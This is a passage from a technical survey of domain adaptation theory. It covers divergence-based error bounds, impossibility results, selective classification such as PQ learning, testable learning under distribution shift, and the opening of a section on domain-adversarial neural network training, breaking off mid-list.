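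To do this they simplified the bound. They dropped the sampling term for the divergence because the unlabelled samples were large, although by the formula above it would have been far larger than the other terms. They also ignored $\lambda$, since a learner with enough target labels to estimate it wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. They argued that $\lambda$ is small for reviews because a single classifier could give positive weight to all positive words and negative weight to all negative ones, whatever the product. This is plausible, but they didn't measure $\lambda$.

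With books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above 1/2, so the bound gave no useful estimate of the size of the error. Its curves still had roughly the same shape as those of the actual error. More distant sources gave higher target error, and the value of $\alpha$ that minimised the bound also gave low test error in each case. The theory also predicts that source data become useless once there are enough target labels (about 3,130 for values close to those in the experiment), and the test results showed the same pattern. This is decent evidence that the distance helps to choose between sources or set $\alpha$, but it comes from one task with one target domain, and $\lambda$ was probably small for that task.

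An experiment in the 2006 paper shows why the distance can't be used alone. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words with their part of speech, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original features, random projections of those features to 200 dimensions, and features from structural correspondence learning, which relates words in the two domains by how often they occur with features common to both.

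| Features | Training loss on source | Estimated distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Random projection brought the domains almost as close together as structural correspondence learning did, but it destroyed information needed for the task, and target error was more than double the error with the original features. Those features did fairly well even though a classifier could tell the domains apart about 95% of the time.

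### Losses other than right or wrong

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the distance beyond classification. Write $R_S(h,h')$ for the average loss when the predictions of $h'$ serve as the correct answers for $h$ on source inputs, and $R_T(h,h')$ for the same average on target inputs. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|R_S(h,h')-R_T(h,h')\big|$$

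With the 0-1 loss this is exactly half the HΔH-divergence, but it also works for regression. They also derived a different bound. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best hypotheses for the source and the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does and squared error does not, then

$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h_T^*)+R_S(h,h_S^*)+\mathrm{disc}+R_T(h_S^*,h_T^*)$$

The new bound can be much tighter than the original when no hypothesis is very accurate. Suppose the same hypothesis is best in both domains, with an error of 10% in each, and training finds it. The original bound is 30% plus the discrepancy, because it counts the 10% once as source error and twice in $\lambda$. The new bound is 10% plus the discrepancy. The original bound can be tighter when the source-optimal classifier relies on a cue that is missing from the target, while a slightly less accurate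 classifier works in both domains. Then $\lambda$ is small, but $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ disagree often.

For a family of kernel methods that includes support vector machines, Mansour and colleagues prove a stronger result. If the class contains the target's labelling rule and the two domains' rules agree on the source sample, then training on the source instead of the target changes the loss on any single example by at most a constant times

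$$\sqrt{\mathrm{disc}/\text{regularisation strength}}$$

This suggests weighting the source examples to minimise the discrepancy, instead of estimating a density ratio. With thresholds in one dimension, each source point gets a weight equal to the share of target points between it and the next source point. But in the threshold example, 80% of target inputs lie outside the source's range, so no weighting can bring the discrepancy below 80%. *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy* (Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) replaced the fixed weights with a more flexible scheme that has better guarantees and did better in its experiments.

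### Comparing with fewer hypotheses

The HΔH-divergence takes the worst pair of hypotheses in the class, but the proof needs only one pair, $h$ and $h^*$. The learner knows $h$, since it is the classifier that came out of training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore keep $h$ fixed and search only over $h'$. The result is the disparity discrepancy:

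$$d_{h,\mathcal H}=\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big(\Pr\nolimits_T[h'\ne h]-\Pr\nolimits_S[h'\ne h]\big)$$

The same three-step proof works with this quantity in place of half the HΔH-divergence. For the threshold at 0.51, the quantity is 44%, which lowers the bound from 85% to 49%. This quantity is also easier to minimise during training, because the search covers one hypothesis instead of two.

The 2019 paper also gives a version for classifiers that assign a score to each of several classes. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a margin loss, which also penalises correct predictions when the correct class scores only slightly higher than the next. Requiring a wider margin reduces the part of the bound that depends on sample size, but makes it harder to keep the source loss and the discrepancy low.

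Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, fix one hypothesis at $h_S^*$, the best classifier for the source. To estimate the source-guided discrepancy, they train a classifier on the source and use it to label both sets of inputs, reversing its labels on the target. They then train a second classifier on these labeled inputs. The source-guided discrepancy is one minus the sum of the second classifier's error rates in the two domains. It never exceeds the discrepancy distance, and in the threshold example it is 40%.

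They also show that using source labels can change which source looks best. In a two-dimensional simulation, one source had its classes ten units apart, left and right, and the target was the same but shifted two units upwards. A classifier trained on this source made no errors on the target. A second source overlapped more with the target, but its classes were arranged differently, and a classifier trained on it had a target loss of 0.49. The H-divergence, here without the factor of two, was 0.69 for the first source and 0.49 for the second, so it favoured the wrong one. The source-guided discrepancy was 0.27 for the first and 0.49 for the second, so it ranked them correctly. The upward shift makes the domains easy to tell apart but has little effect on a classifier that separates left from right.

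The localised discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues (2020) goes further by considering only hypotheses with source error up to some limit $r$. Hypotheses that do badly on the source can be excluded because $h^*$ has a combined error of $\lambda$, so its source error is at most $\lambda$. They prove the bound for any $r$ greater than $\lambda$. In the threshold example with $r=10\%$, only thresholds between 0.48 and 0.52 remain. Any two of these disagree more often on the narrow source than on the wide target, so the localised discrepancy is zero.

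| Measure | Hypotheses compared | Discrepancy | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | any two | 80% | 85% |
| Disparity discrepancy | trained classifier and any other | 44% | 49% |
| Source-guided discrepancy | source-optimal classifier and any other | 40% | 45% |
| Localised discrepancy, $r=10\%$ | any two with source error up to 10% | 0% | 5% |

The actual target error is 1%. Unlike the HΔH-divergence, localised discrepancy also depends on the direction of transfer. If the wide domain is the source and the narrow one the target, it returns to 80% for $r=10\%$. Transfer in this direction is in fact harder, because a misplaced threshold affects a larger share of the target than of the source.

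These improvements don't necessarily carry over to neural networks. *Domain Discrepancy Measure for Complex Models in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) measured the discrepancy between two identical domains of handwritten digits, where it should be close to zero. With a linear model, the H-divergence was 0.12 and the source-guided discrepancy was 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a small neural network, they were 0.88 and 0.84, probably because a flexible network can pick up accidental differences between two samples, which the large sampling term in the theorem allows for.

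Lee and colleagues train one classifier on source labels and another that also uses unlabelled target inputs, then measure how often the two disagree on the target. This avoids searching for a worst case. The measured disagreement rate was 0.013 for the same network and digits.

### Bounds with other divergences

Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, address a mismatch between theory and practice. The HΔH-divergence inspired the adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues, but that method in practice minimises a different quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This belongs to the family of f-divergences, each defined by a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$:

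$$D_\phi=\int p_T(x)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\right)dx$$

Their bound replaces the discrepancy with

$$\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\mathbb E_S[\ell(h,h')]-\mathbb E_T[\phi^*(\ell(h,h'))]\Big|,\qquad \phi^*(t)=\sup_{x\ge0}\,(xt-\phi(x))$$

This extends the theory to divergences people actually minimise, but the bound is no tighter than the one based on the disparity discrepancy. Because $\phi(1)=0$, $\phi^*(t)$ is never less than $t$, so for the same loss the new measure is never smaller than the disparity discrepancy. It can even be positive for identical domains. For the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, $\phi^*(1)=1.25$, so if $h'$ disagrees with $h$ on every input, the measure is at least $|1-1.25|=0.25$ when source and target are the same.

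Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, remove the absolute value and add a scaling parameter. Without the absolute value, the expression can't exceed the f-divergence, which is zero for identical domains. They also use localisation to prove a bound that tightens faster as the sample grows, and they report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

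*Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation* (Dhouib and Maghsudi, 2022) also tightens the source error term, replacing $R_S(h)$ with the lowest value of $R_T(h,h')+R_S(h')$ over all $h'$ in the class. Choosing $h'=h$ gives $R_S(h)$, so the new term is never larger. For the threshold at 0.51, choosing $h'$ at 0.5 reduces the term from 5% to 1%.

### The term that remains

All of these bounds contain a term that depends on target labels. The bounds of Zhang, Acuna, Dhouib and their co-authors use $\lambda$ or a close variant. Those of Mansour and Kuroki use the disagreement between the source-optimal and target-optimal classifiers, together with the lowest error any hypothesis achieves on the target. Lee and colleagues call the disagreement term "infeasible", and their own bound contains a similar one.

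Suppose that, in the threshold example, the correct label instead changes at 0.5 in the source but at 0.9 in the target. The source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same as before, so every discrepancy in the table is unchanged. A learner who assumes that $\lambda$ is zero and sets $r=10\%$ would still calculate a bound of 5%, but the threshold at 0.51 now has a target error of 39%. The theorem remains true because its proof requires $r$ to be greater than $\lambda$, which is now 40%, but the learner has no way of finding out that $\lambda$ is so large.

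A higher $r$ is less likely to exclude $h^*$, but it makes the discrepancy larger. If $r$ is so low that it excludes $h^*$, the best joint error among the remaining hypotheses may exceed $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues respond that one has to assume a small $\lambda$ anyway, since adaptation would otherwise fail.

Researchers still use the original bound to justify new methods. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) starts from a trained source model, so it concentrates on reducing the divergence. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) argues that a classifier can fail on the target even when the HΔH-divergence is low, for example when class imbalance changes the probability of each label given an input. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) argues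 that existing adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the error of pre-trained models. None of this contradicts the 2010 theorem, which holds for any pair of domains, but a low divergence is reassuring only if there is separate reason to believe that $\lambda$ is small.

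## What no method can guarantee: results from 2010 onward

Source training cannot reduce two terms in the error bound: the discrepancy between the input distributions and the joint error $\lambda$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee low target error if only one of these terms is assumed to be small, even under covariate shift.

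### Twelve points in a row

In one example, twelve points lie in a row, alternating between target and source, with a target point on the far left. The six source points have label 0 and the six target points have label 1. Each domain's distribution is uniform over its six points. The hypothesis class contains every threshold that predicts 1 to its left and 0 to its right.

Covariate shift holds because the domains share no points, so no input changes its label. The HΔH-divergence is also small. Two thresholds disagree only on the points between them, and the numbers of source and target points differ by at most one in any stretch of the row. An interval's probability therefore differs by at most 1/6 between the domains, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1/6.

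Yet no threshold does well on both source and target. A threshold at the far left classifies every source point correctly and every target point incorrectly. Moving it past the first target point corrects one target error, but moving it past the next source point adds a source error. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates is 5/6, so $\lambda=5/6$. For the far-left threshold, the bound on target error is $0+1/6+5/6=1$, which equals its actual target error.

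With 100 points in each domain, the largest difference between intervals falls to 1% and $\lambda$ rises to 99%. The class can still fit the target, since a threshold at the far right makes no target errors, but the source data give no reason to choose that threshold.

Ben-David and his co-authors argue that real data resemble this example in that the same input rarely appears in both samples when the set of possible inputs is very large. Almost any labels are then consistent with covariate shift, so the covariate shift assumption is useful only with a further assumption that connects the labels of different inputs.

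### Two tasks with the same data

Reweighting the source can't solve this problem. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. The class is the same as before.

Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of source inputs above 0.9. This classifier predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting the source to match the target leaves only the examples above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the threshold moves to 1 and the classifier predicts 1 for every target input. Which of them is right depends on labels the learner doesn't have:

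| True label of all target inputs | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, reweighted | $\lambda$ before | $\lambda$ after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

If the target labels are 0, the covariate shift assumption fails, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. Importance weighting relies on that assumption, so its failure here is expected. But the source data and the unlabelled target inputs are the same in both rows, so the learner cannot use them to determine whether to reweight. Even knowing the original $\lambda$ would be misleading, because it is lower in the row where reweighting fails.

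Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, makes the general point that reweighting to reduce discrepancy can raise $\lambda$ by any amount without the learner detecting it. Here, reweighting reduces the halved HΔH-divergence from 90% to zero in both rows, but $\lambda$ falls to zero in one and rises to 100% in the other.

### The argument behind the theorems

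Ben-David, Luu and colleagues call a learner successful if its target error is close to the lowest in the class. They prove that under covariate shift, neither a small HΔH-divergence nor a small $\lambda$ guarantees success. In both cases, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives the algorithm an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

The target labels for the twelve points could be all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and the learner sees the same data. Each prediction its classifier makes on the target is wrong under exactly one of the two labellings, so the two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. An opponent who knows the algorithm can choose the labelling that more often gives an error rate of 50% or more. In the worst case, the algorithm does no better than tossing a coin for each input.

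For the theorem about small $\lambda$, Ben-David and his co-authors combine the two examples. They keep the source from the reweighting example up to 0.9 and alternate source and target points above that. The domains then share no inputs, so covariate shift holds whether the target labels are all 1 or all 0. In either case $\lambda$ is at most 20%, and narrowing the region above 0.9 brings $\lambda$ arbitrarily close to zero, while the discrepancy remains large.

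The theorems apply to any use of these data, including methods that first learn new features and then align them. The same argument limits methods that only try to estimate target accuracy, because a classifier's error can be 0% under one labelling and 100% under the other.

Ben-David and his co-authors conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" here. If both the discrepancy and $\lambda$ are small, the error bound guarantees success, and if either is large, covariate shift can't make up for it. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for importance weighting, which assume support overlap as well as covariate shift. Ben-David and his co-authors remark that giving every target point a tiny source probability would restore overlap without changing their conclusion. That is true for any fixed sample size, but with enough source data the missing labels would appear.

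The theorems show that the remaining assumptions alone cannot guarantee successful adaptation. They do not imply that adaptation fails whenever the discrepancy is large. The part-of-speech tagger with the original features did fairly well on biomedical text even though the domains were easy to tell apart.

### How many examples overlap requires

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied how much data a learner needs when the domains do overlap. They assume covariate shift and a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the target. They also assume that no input is more than twice as likely in the target as in the source, so no importance weight exceeds 2. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact result. With $s$ labelled source examples and $t$ unlabelled target inputs,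 no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$s+t<\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,|\mathcal X|}$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and for $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ the learner needs at least 810,000 examples. With 60 features it needs at least 830 million.

A simple case explains the square root. Suppose half of all inputs have label 1 and half have label 0, in no discernible pattern. The source covers all inputs evenly, while the target covers only those labelled 1 or only those labelled 0. The class contains two classifiers, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them makes no errors on the target. To find out which one, the learner needs an input that occurs in both samples. As in the birthday problem, this becomes likely once each sample has around $\sqrt{|\mathcal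 X|}$ members. The correct importance weights are all 0 or 2, but the learner doesn't know which inputs get which weight. The HΔH-divergence is zero and $\lambda$ is 50%.

The chance of a match depends on the product of the two sample sizes, so unlabelled target inputs can make up for a shortage of source labels. With 40 features and only 100 labelled source examples, a learner would need about 11 billion target inputs to get one match. Ben-David and Urner prove that, in several settings, a learner with enough unlabelled target inputs needs no more than the usual number of source labels.

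Other assumptions make the problem much easier. If no weight exceeds 2, target error is at most twice source error. If the class also contains a perfect classifier for the source, ordinary source training brings both errors towards zero. The bound is of little use when some source error is unavoidable. For example, with weights up to 10, a source error of 10% gives a bound of 100%.

Alternatively, one can assume that labels rarely change between nearby inputs. Let $\varphi(L)$ be the probability that a target input has some other input whose label differs from its own by more than $L$ times the distance between them. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each target input the label of the closest source example. According to Ben-David, its expected target error under covariate shift is at most

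$$2\,\mathrm{opt}_T+\varphi(L)+\frac{4L\sqrt k}{C}\,m^{-1/(k+1)}$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}_T$ is the lowest possible target error, $k$ is the number of input dimensions, $m$ is the number of source examples, and $C$ is a lower bound on the ratio of source to target probability over a family of regions. No term depends on the number of possible inputs, but with ten input dimensions, halving the last term requires 2,048 times as many source examples.

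### Finer relations between domains

All these lower bounds concern the worst case, which may be unlikely in practice because nobody chooses a hospital's labels to defeat its learning algorithm. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* instead assumes a probability distribution over possible tasks. It proves that the uncertainty left in the target labels after the learner has seen its data sets a lower limit on any learner's risk. For the twelve points, if both target labellings were equally likely beforehand, each target label remains uncertain by one bit. If one was 99 times as likely as the other, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. The difference comes entirely from prior knowledge, which must be correct.

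Another reply is that overlap and discrepancy are crude descriptions of how two domains relate. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) introduced the transfer exponent, which describes how quickly source data become scarce relative to target data as the region around a target input shrinks. A pair of domains has exponent $\gamma$ if, for every target input and every distance $r$, the source probability of the region within $r$ of that input is at least a constant times $r^\gamma$ times the region's target probability.

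For example, suppose target inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and the source density is $2x$, so source inputs are rare near zero. The importance weight $1/(2x)$ is unbounded and has an infinite second moment, so the guarantees for weighted training don't apply. But the transfer exponent is only 1, and Kpotufe and Martinet's results for nearest-neighbour methods still apply if the labels vary smoothly.

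Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020), define a version of the exponent, $\rho$, in terms of errors. If a classifier's source error exceeds the lowest in the class by $e$, its target error exceeds that of the source-optimal classifier by at most about $e^{1/\rho}$. With $\rho=2$, an excess of 1% on the source can become 10% on the target.

If the learner also has labelled target data, it can bring its excess target error down to about

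$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_S}\right)^{1/(2\rho)}+\mathcal E_T(h_S^*),\;\left(\frac{d}{n_T}\right)^{1/2}\right\}$$

without knowing $\rho$. Here $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of labelled examples, $d$ is the VC dimension, and $\mathcal E_T(h_S^*)$ is how much worse the source-optimal classifier does on the target than the best classifier in the class. If that term is zero, $d=10$ and $\rho=2$, then 100,000 source examples are worth about 1,000 target examples. If it is not zero, no amount of source data will remove it.

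A few target labels can resolve some adaptation problems but may not help with others. In the twelve-point example, a single label would settle whether the target is all-1 or all-0. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies domain generalisation when an adversary chooses the domains and the learner also has a sample of labelled target examples. In the worst case, the learner needs essentially as many source examples as it would without the target sample, until that sample reaches the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$, which is enough to learn from the target alone.

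Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, characterise when combining source and target data helps. In the "weak transfer" regime, the more informative dataset determines the best possible rate, as in the minimum above. In the "strong transfer" regime, the two datasets contain complementary information, and a learner that uses both can improve much faster.

### Refusing to label some inputs

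A learner without target labels can still obtain guarantees if it may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let a classifier reject individual target inputs. They assume that some hypothesis in the class is perfect in both domains, but they place no restriction on the target inputs, which an adversary may choose. The aim is to ensure, with high probability, that

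$$\Pr\nolimits_S[\text{reject}]+\Pr\nolimits_T[\text{accept and predict wrongly}]\le\epsilon$$

This is called PQ learning, after the symbols P and Q for the two distributions. The formula limits rejections on the source because no method can limit them on every target. If the target inputs are unlike anything in the source, rejecting them all may be the only safe option. The target rejection rate can exceed the source rate by at most half the total variation $d_1$.

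Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled source data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the source sample but disagrees with it on many target inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, then search again among the target inputs that are left. Stop when no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small fraction of the target sample.

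The algorithm works because the true labelling rule is among the classifiers it searches. That rule agrees with $h$ on the source sample, so the search would continue if $h$ were wrong on many accepted target inputs.

Suppose source inputs lie between 0 and 0.4 and all have label 1, target inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes from 1 to 0 at 0.5. Training might return the classifier "always 1", which is wrong on half the target. A classifier that switches from 1 to 0 at 0.4 fits the source just as well and disagrees with "always 1" on 60% of target inputs, so Rejectron rejects everything above 0.4. This removes all the errors but also rejects the inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, which "always 1" had labelled correctly.

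For a class of VC dimension $d=10$, with $n=100{,}000$ inputs from each domain and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem guarantees that Rejectron rejects at most about 10% of source inputs and mislabels at most about 20% of target inputs. These bounds fall as $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the error of ordinary learning without a shift falls as $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable in the worst case. They also trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that ignores labels kept accuracy high and rejected mostly capitals.

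A low rejection rate on the source can hide a high rejection rate for a group that is rare there. If the source is 99% group A and 1% group B, rejecting everyone in B adds only one percentage point to the source rejection rate. In a target that is 90% B, it leaves nine people in ten without a prediction. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases, and give the example of face classifiers probably trained mostly on light-skinned people. They recommend collecting more diverse data, even if it is more expensive.

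Rejecting some points also doesn't solve the problem of a large $\lambda$. On the twelve points, Rejectron would start from "always 0", reject the leftmost target point and mislabel the other five. Its guarantee doesn't apply, because no threshold is perfect in both domains. If the best shared hypothesis has an error of up to $\eta$ in each domain, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the combined rate of errors and rejections can be forced up to the order of $\sqrt\eta$. An $\eta$ of 1% can therefore lead to a combined rate of about 10%, up to a constant factor.

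### Refusing a whole target domain

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the target domain as a whole. It examines labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, then either rejects or outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most $\epsilon$.
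- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could be sound by rejecting everything. The soundness condition as stated assumes that some hypothesis has zero error in both domains. If none does, the guaranteed error bound becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$.

Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. Suppose the source and target have identical input distributions, but every correct label is flipped in the target. The learner has to accept because the input distributions match, yet a classifier that was perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. So although a testable learner can check the discrepancy instead of assuming it is small, it still has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

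Testing whether two distributions are identical can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so the learner tests only for differences that matter to its hypothesis class. In one method, it compares moments, which are averages of products of features such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_1^2x_3$. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between the domains, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign.

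The proof bounds the true labelling rule from below and above by two low-degree polynomials that are close together on the source. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the source and target moments match, polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The fitted polynomial therefore stays close to the true rule on the target, even though the learner has no target labels.

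Source data may determine a linear classifier's boundary almost exactly. The learner then only has to check that few target inputs fall where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. But when nearly all source inputs have the same label, the data may barely constrain the boundary. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that the target inputs are also concentrated on one side.

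Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, treat these checks as tests of a localised discrepancy. They fix the trained classifier $\hat f$ and a neighbourhood of hypotheses that must include the true rule. They then test whether any hypothesis in the neighbourhood disagrees with $\hat f$ much more often on the target than on the source. A smaller neighbourhood makes this easier to test, but the training algorithm must then get closer to the true rule. If the neighbourhood is the whole hypothesis class, the localised discrepancy is the disparity discrepancy.

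The completeness condition of 2023 allows a learner to reject any shift, even a harmless one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also construct learners that must accept a wide family of targets. For intersections of linear classifiers, their test checks whether the target puts unusually many inputs near the learned boundary. A target can pass even if it has several peaks or heavy tails, as long as it is neither too spread out nor too concentrated.

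### When certification is efficient

All these algorithms accept arbitrary target inputs, but the efficient ones make strong assumptions about the source. Klivans and colleagues obtained these running times in 2023, with $d$ features:

| Class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers through the origin | centred and scaled log-concave (a family that includes normal distributions) | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
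| All linear classifiers, perfect in both domains | standard normal | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| All linear classifiers, arbitrary labels | standard normal, or uniform on binary features | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$, arbitrary labels | uniform on binary features | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

These times are much shorter than exhaustive search would take but can still be impractical. For example, 100 features have about 4.6 million moments up to degree four. Some classes are provably harder to certify than to learn. For monotone functions of binary features, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt d$, while testable learning takes time exponential in $d$.

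Later work covers more kinds of model. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) improved the algorithms for regions bounded by several linear classifiers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gave the first efficient algorithms for broad classes of nonconvex regression problems, including learning simple neural networks. When the source inputs are bounded, they run as fast as the best known algorithms for learning without a shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert.

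Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without the assumptions about the source, rejecting whole domains is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. A learner that rejects a target has found a way to distinguish it from the source. Their algorithm uses these distinctions repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. It keeps the classifier where the learner accepts, and rejects regions that contain almost only target inputs.

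Certifying linear classifiers for arbitrary sources is therefore at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (logical rules of the form "A and B, or C and D"), a long-standing open problem that most researchers believe is intractable. However, the paper also shows that a learner can learn linear classifiers efficiently, with no assumption about either distribution, if it can query the labels of source inputs of its choice before it receives the target data.

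For well-behaved sources, certification has become faster. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, repeatedly remove groups of target inputs that are far more common in the target than in the source. For DNF formulas with $s$ terms and uniform binary source inputs, this reduces the time for learning with single rejections from $d^{\tilde O(\sqrt s)}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. If the learner may reject a share $\eta$ of source inputs, the error on accepted target inputs is at most

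$$\lambda_T+\frac1\eta\left(\lambda_S+\min_{f}R_S(f)\right)+\epsilon$$

where $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_T$ are the source and target errors of the best shared hypothesis. If these two errors and the lowest source error are all 1%, then rejecting up to 10% of source inputs gives a bound of 21%, plus $\epsilon$. Allowing 50% rejections lowers it to 5%.

Stavropoulos improves the guarantee for rejecting whole domains by changing what the learner minimises. His shift multiaccuracy error is

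$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big(\Pr\nolimits_T[h\ne f]-R_S(f)\big)$$

which needs only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. The best shared hypothesis $f^*$ is one of the candidates, so $h$ disagrees with it on the target at most $R_S(f^*)$ plus this quantity of the time. Adding the target error of $f^*$ shows that target error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus $\lambda$. In the earlier example of one hypothesis that is best in both domains with 10% error in each, this lowers the guaranteed error from 30% to 20%, plus $\epsilon$.

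The improved guarantee can still be hard to achieve computationally. For linear classifiers with normally distributed source inputs, Stavropoulos proves that statistical query algorithms need time $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ to achieve it. These algorithms use data only through approximate averages, and they include many common methods, such as gradient descent.

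## Making source and target features indistinguishable, 2014-2018

The error bound of Ben-David and colleagues treats the inputs as fixed. From 2014, researchers trained neural networks to reduce one of the bound's terms by computing features whose source and target distributions are hard to tell apart.

Let $f$ be the part of a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector of features $z=f(x)$. For classifiers that take $z$ as their input, the bound becomes

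$$R_T\le R_S+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(f)+\lambda(f)$$

With fixed inputs, training can't change the last two terms. If training can also change $f$, it can reduce the divergence using only unlabelled inputs. Changing $f$ also changes $\lambda$, but the new objectives leave $\lambda$ out because measuring it requires target labels.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced domain-adversarial training, and Ganin and colleagues extended it with more theory and experiments. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has three parts:

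- The feature extractor $f$ turns an input into features.
- The label predictor $g$ turns the features into a probability for each label.
- The domain classifier $d$ turns the same features into a probability that the example came from the target.

The label loss $L_{\text{label}}$ is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that $g$ gives to the correct label, taken over the $n$ labelled source examples. The domain loss does the same for the domain classifier, using the $n$ source inputs $x_i$ and $m$ target inputs $x'_j$:

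$$L_{\text{dom}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1-d(f(x_i))\big)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log d(f(x'_j))$$

The full objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(f,g)-\kappa\,L_{\text{dom}}(f,d)$$

Training updates the domain classifier to lower the domain loss and the feature extractor to raise it. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much matching the domains counts relative to classifying the source correctly.

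For fixed features, the best possible domain classifier has a loss of $2\log2-2\,\mathrm{JS}$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the source and target feature distributions. Changing the features to raise that loss therefore makes the distributions more similar. When they match exactly, the classifier can do no better than guess, and the loss reaches its maximum of $2\log2$, about 1.39.

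Standard training software minimises a single loss, while this objective needs one part of the network to minimise what another maximises. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that come back by $-\kappa$. In the image experiments, one training step went like this:

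1. Take 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
2. Compute the features of all 128.
3. Run the label predictor on the 64 source images and compute the label loss.
4. Run the domain classifier on all 128 and compute the domain loss.
5. Send both gradients backwards through the network. The domain gradient changes sign at the reversal layer before it enters the feature extractor.
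6. Update all three parts by gradient descent with learning rate $\mu$:

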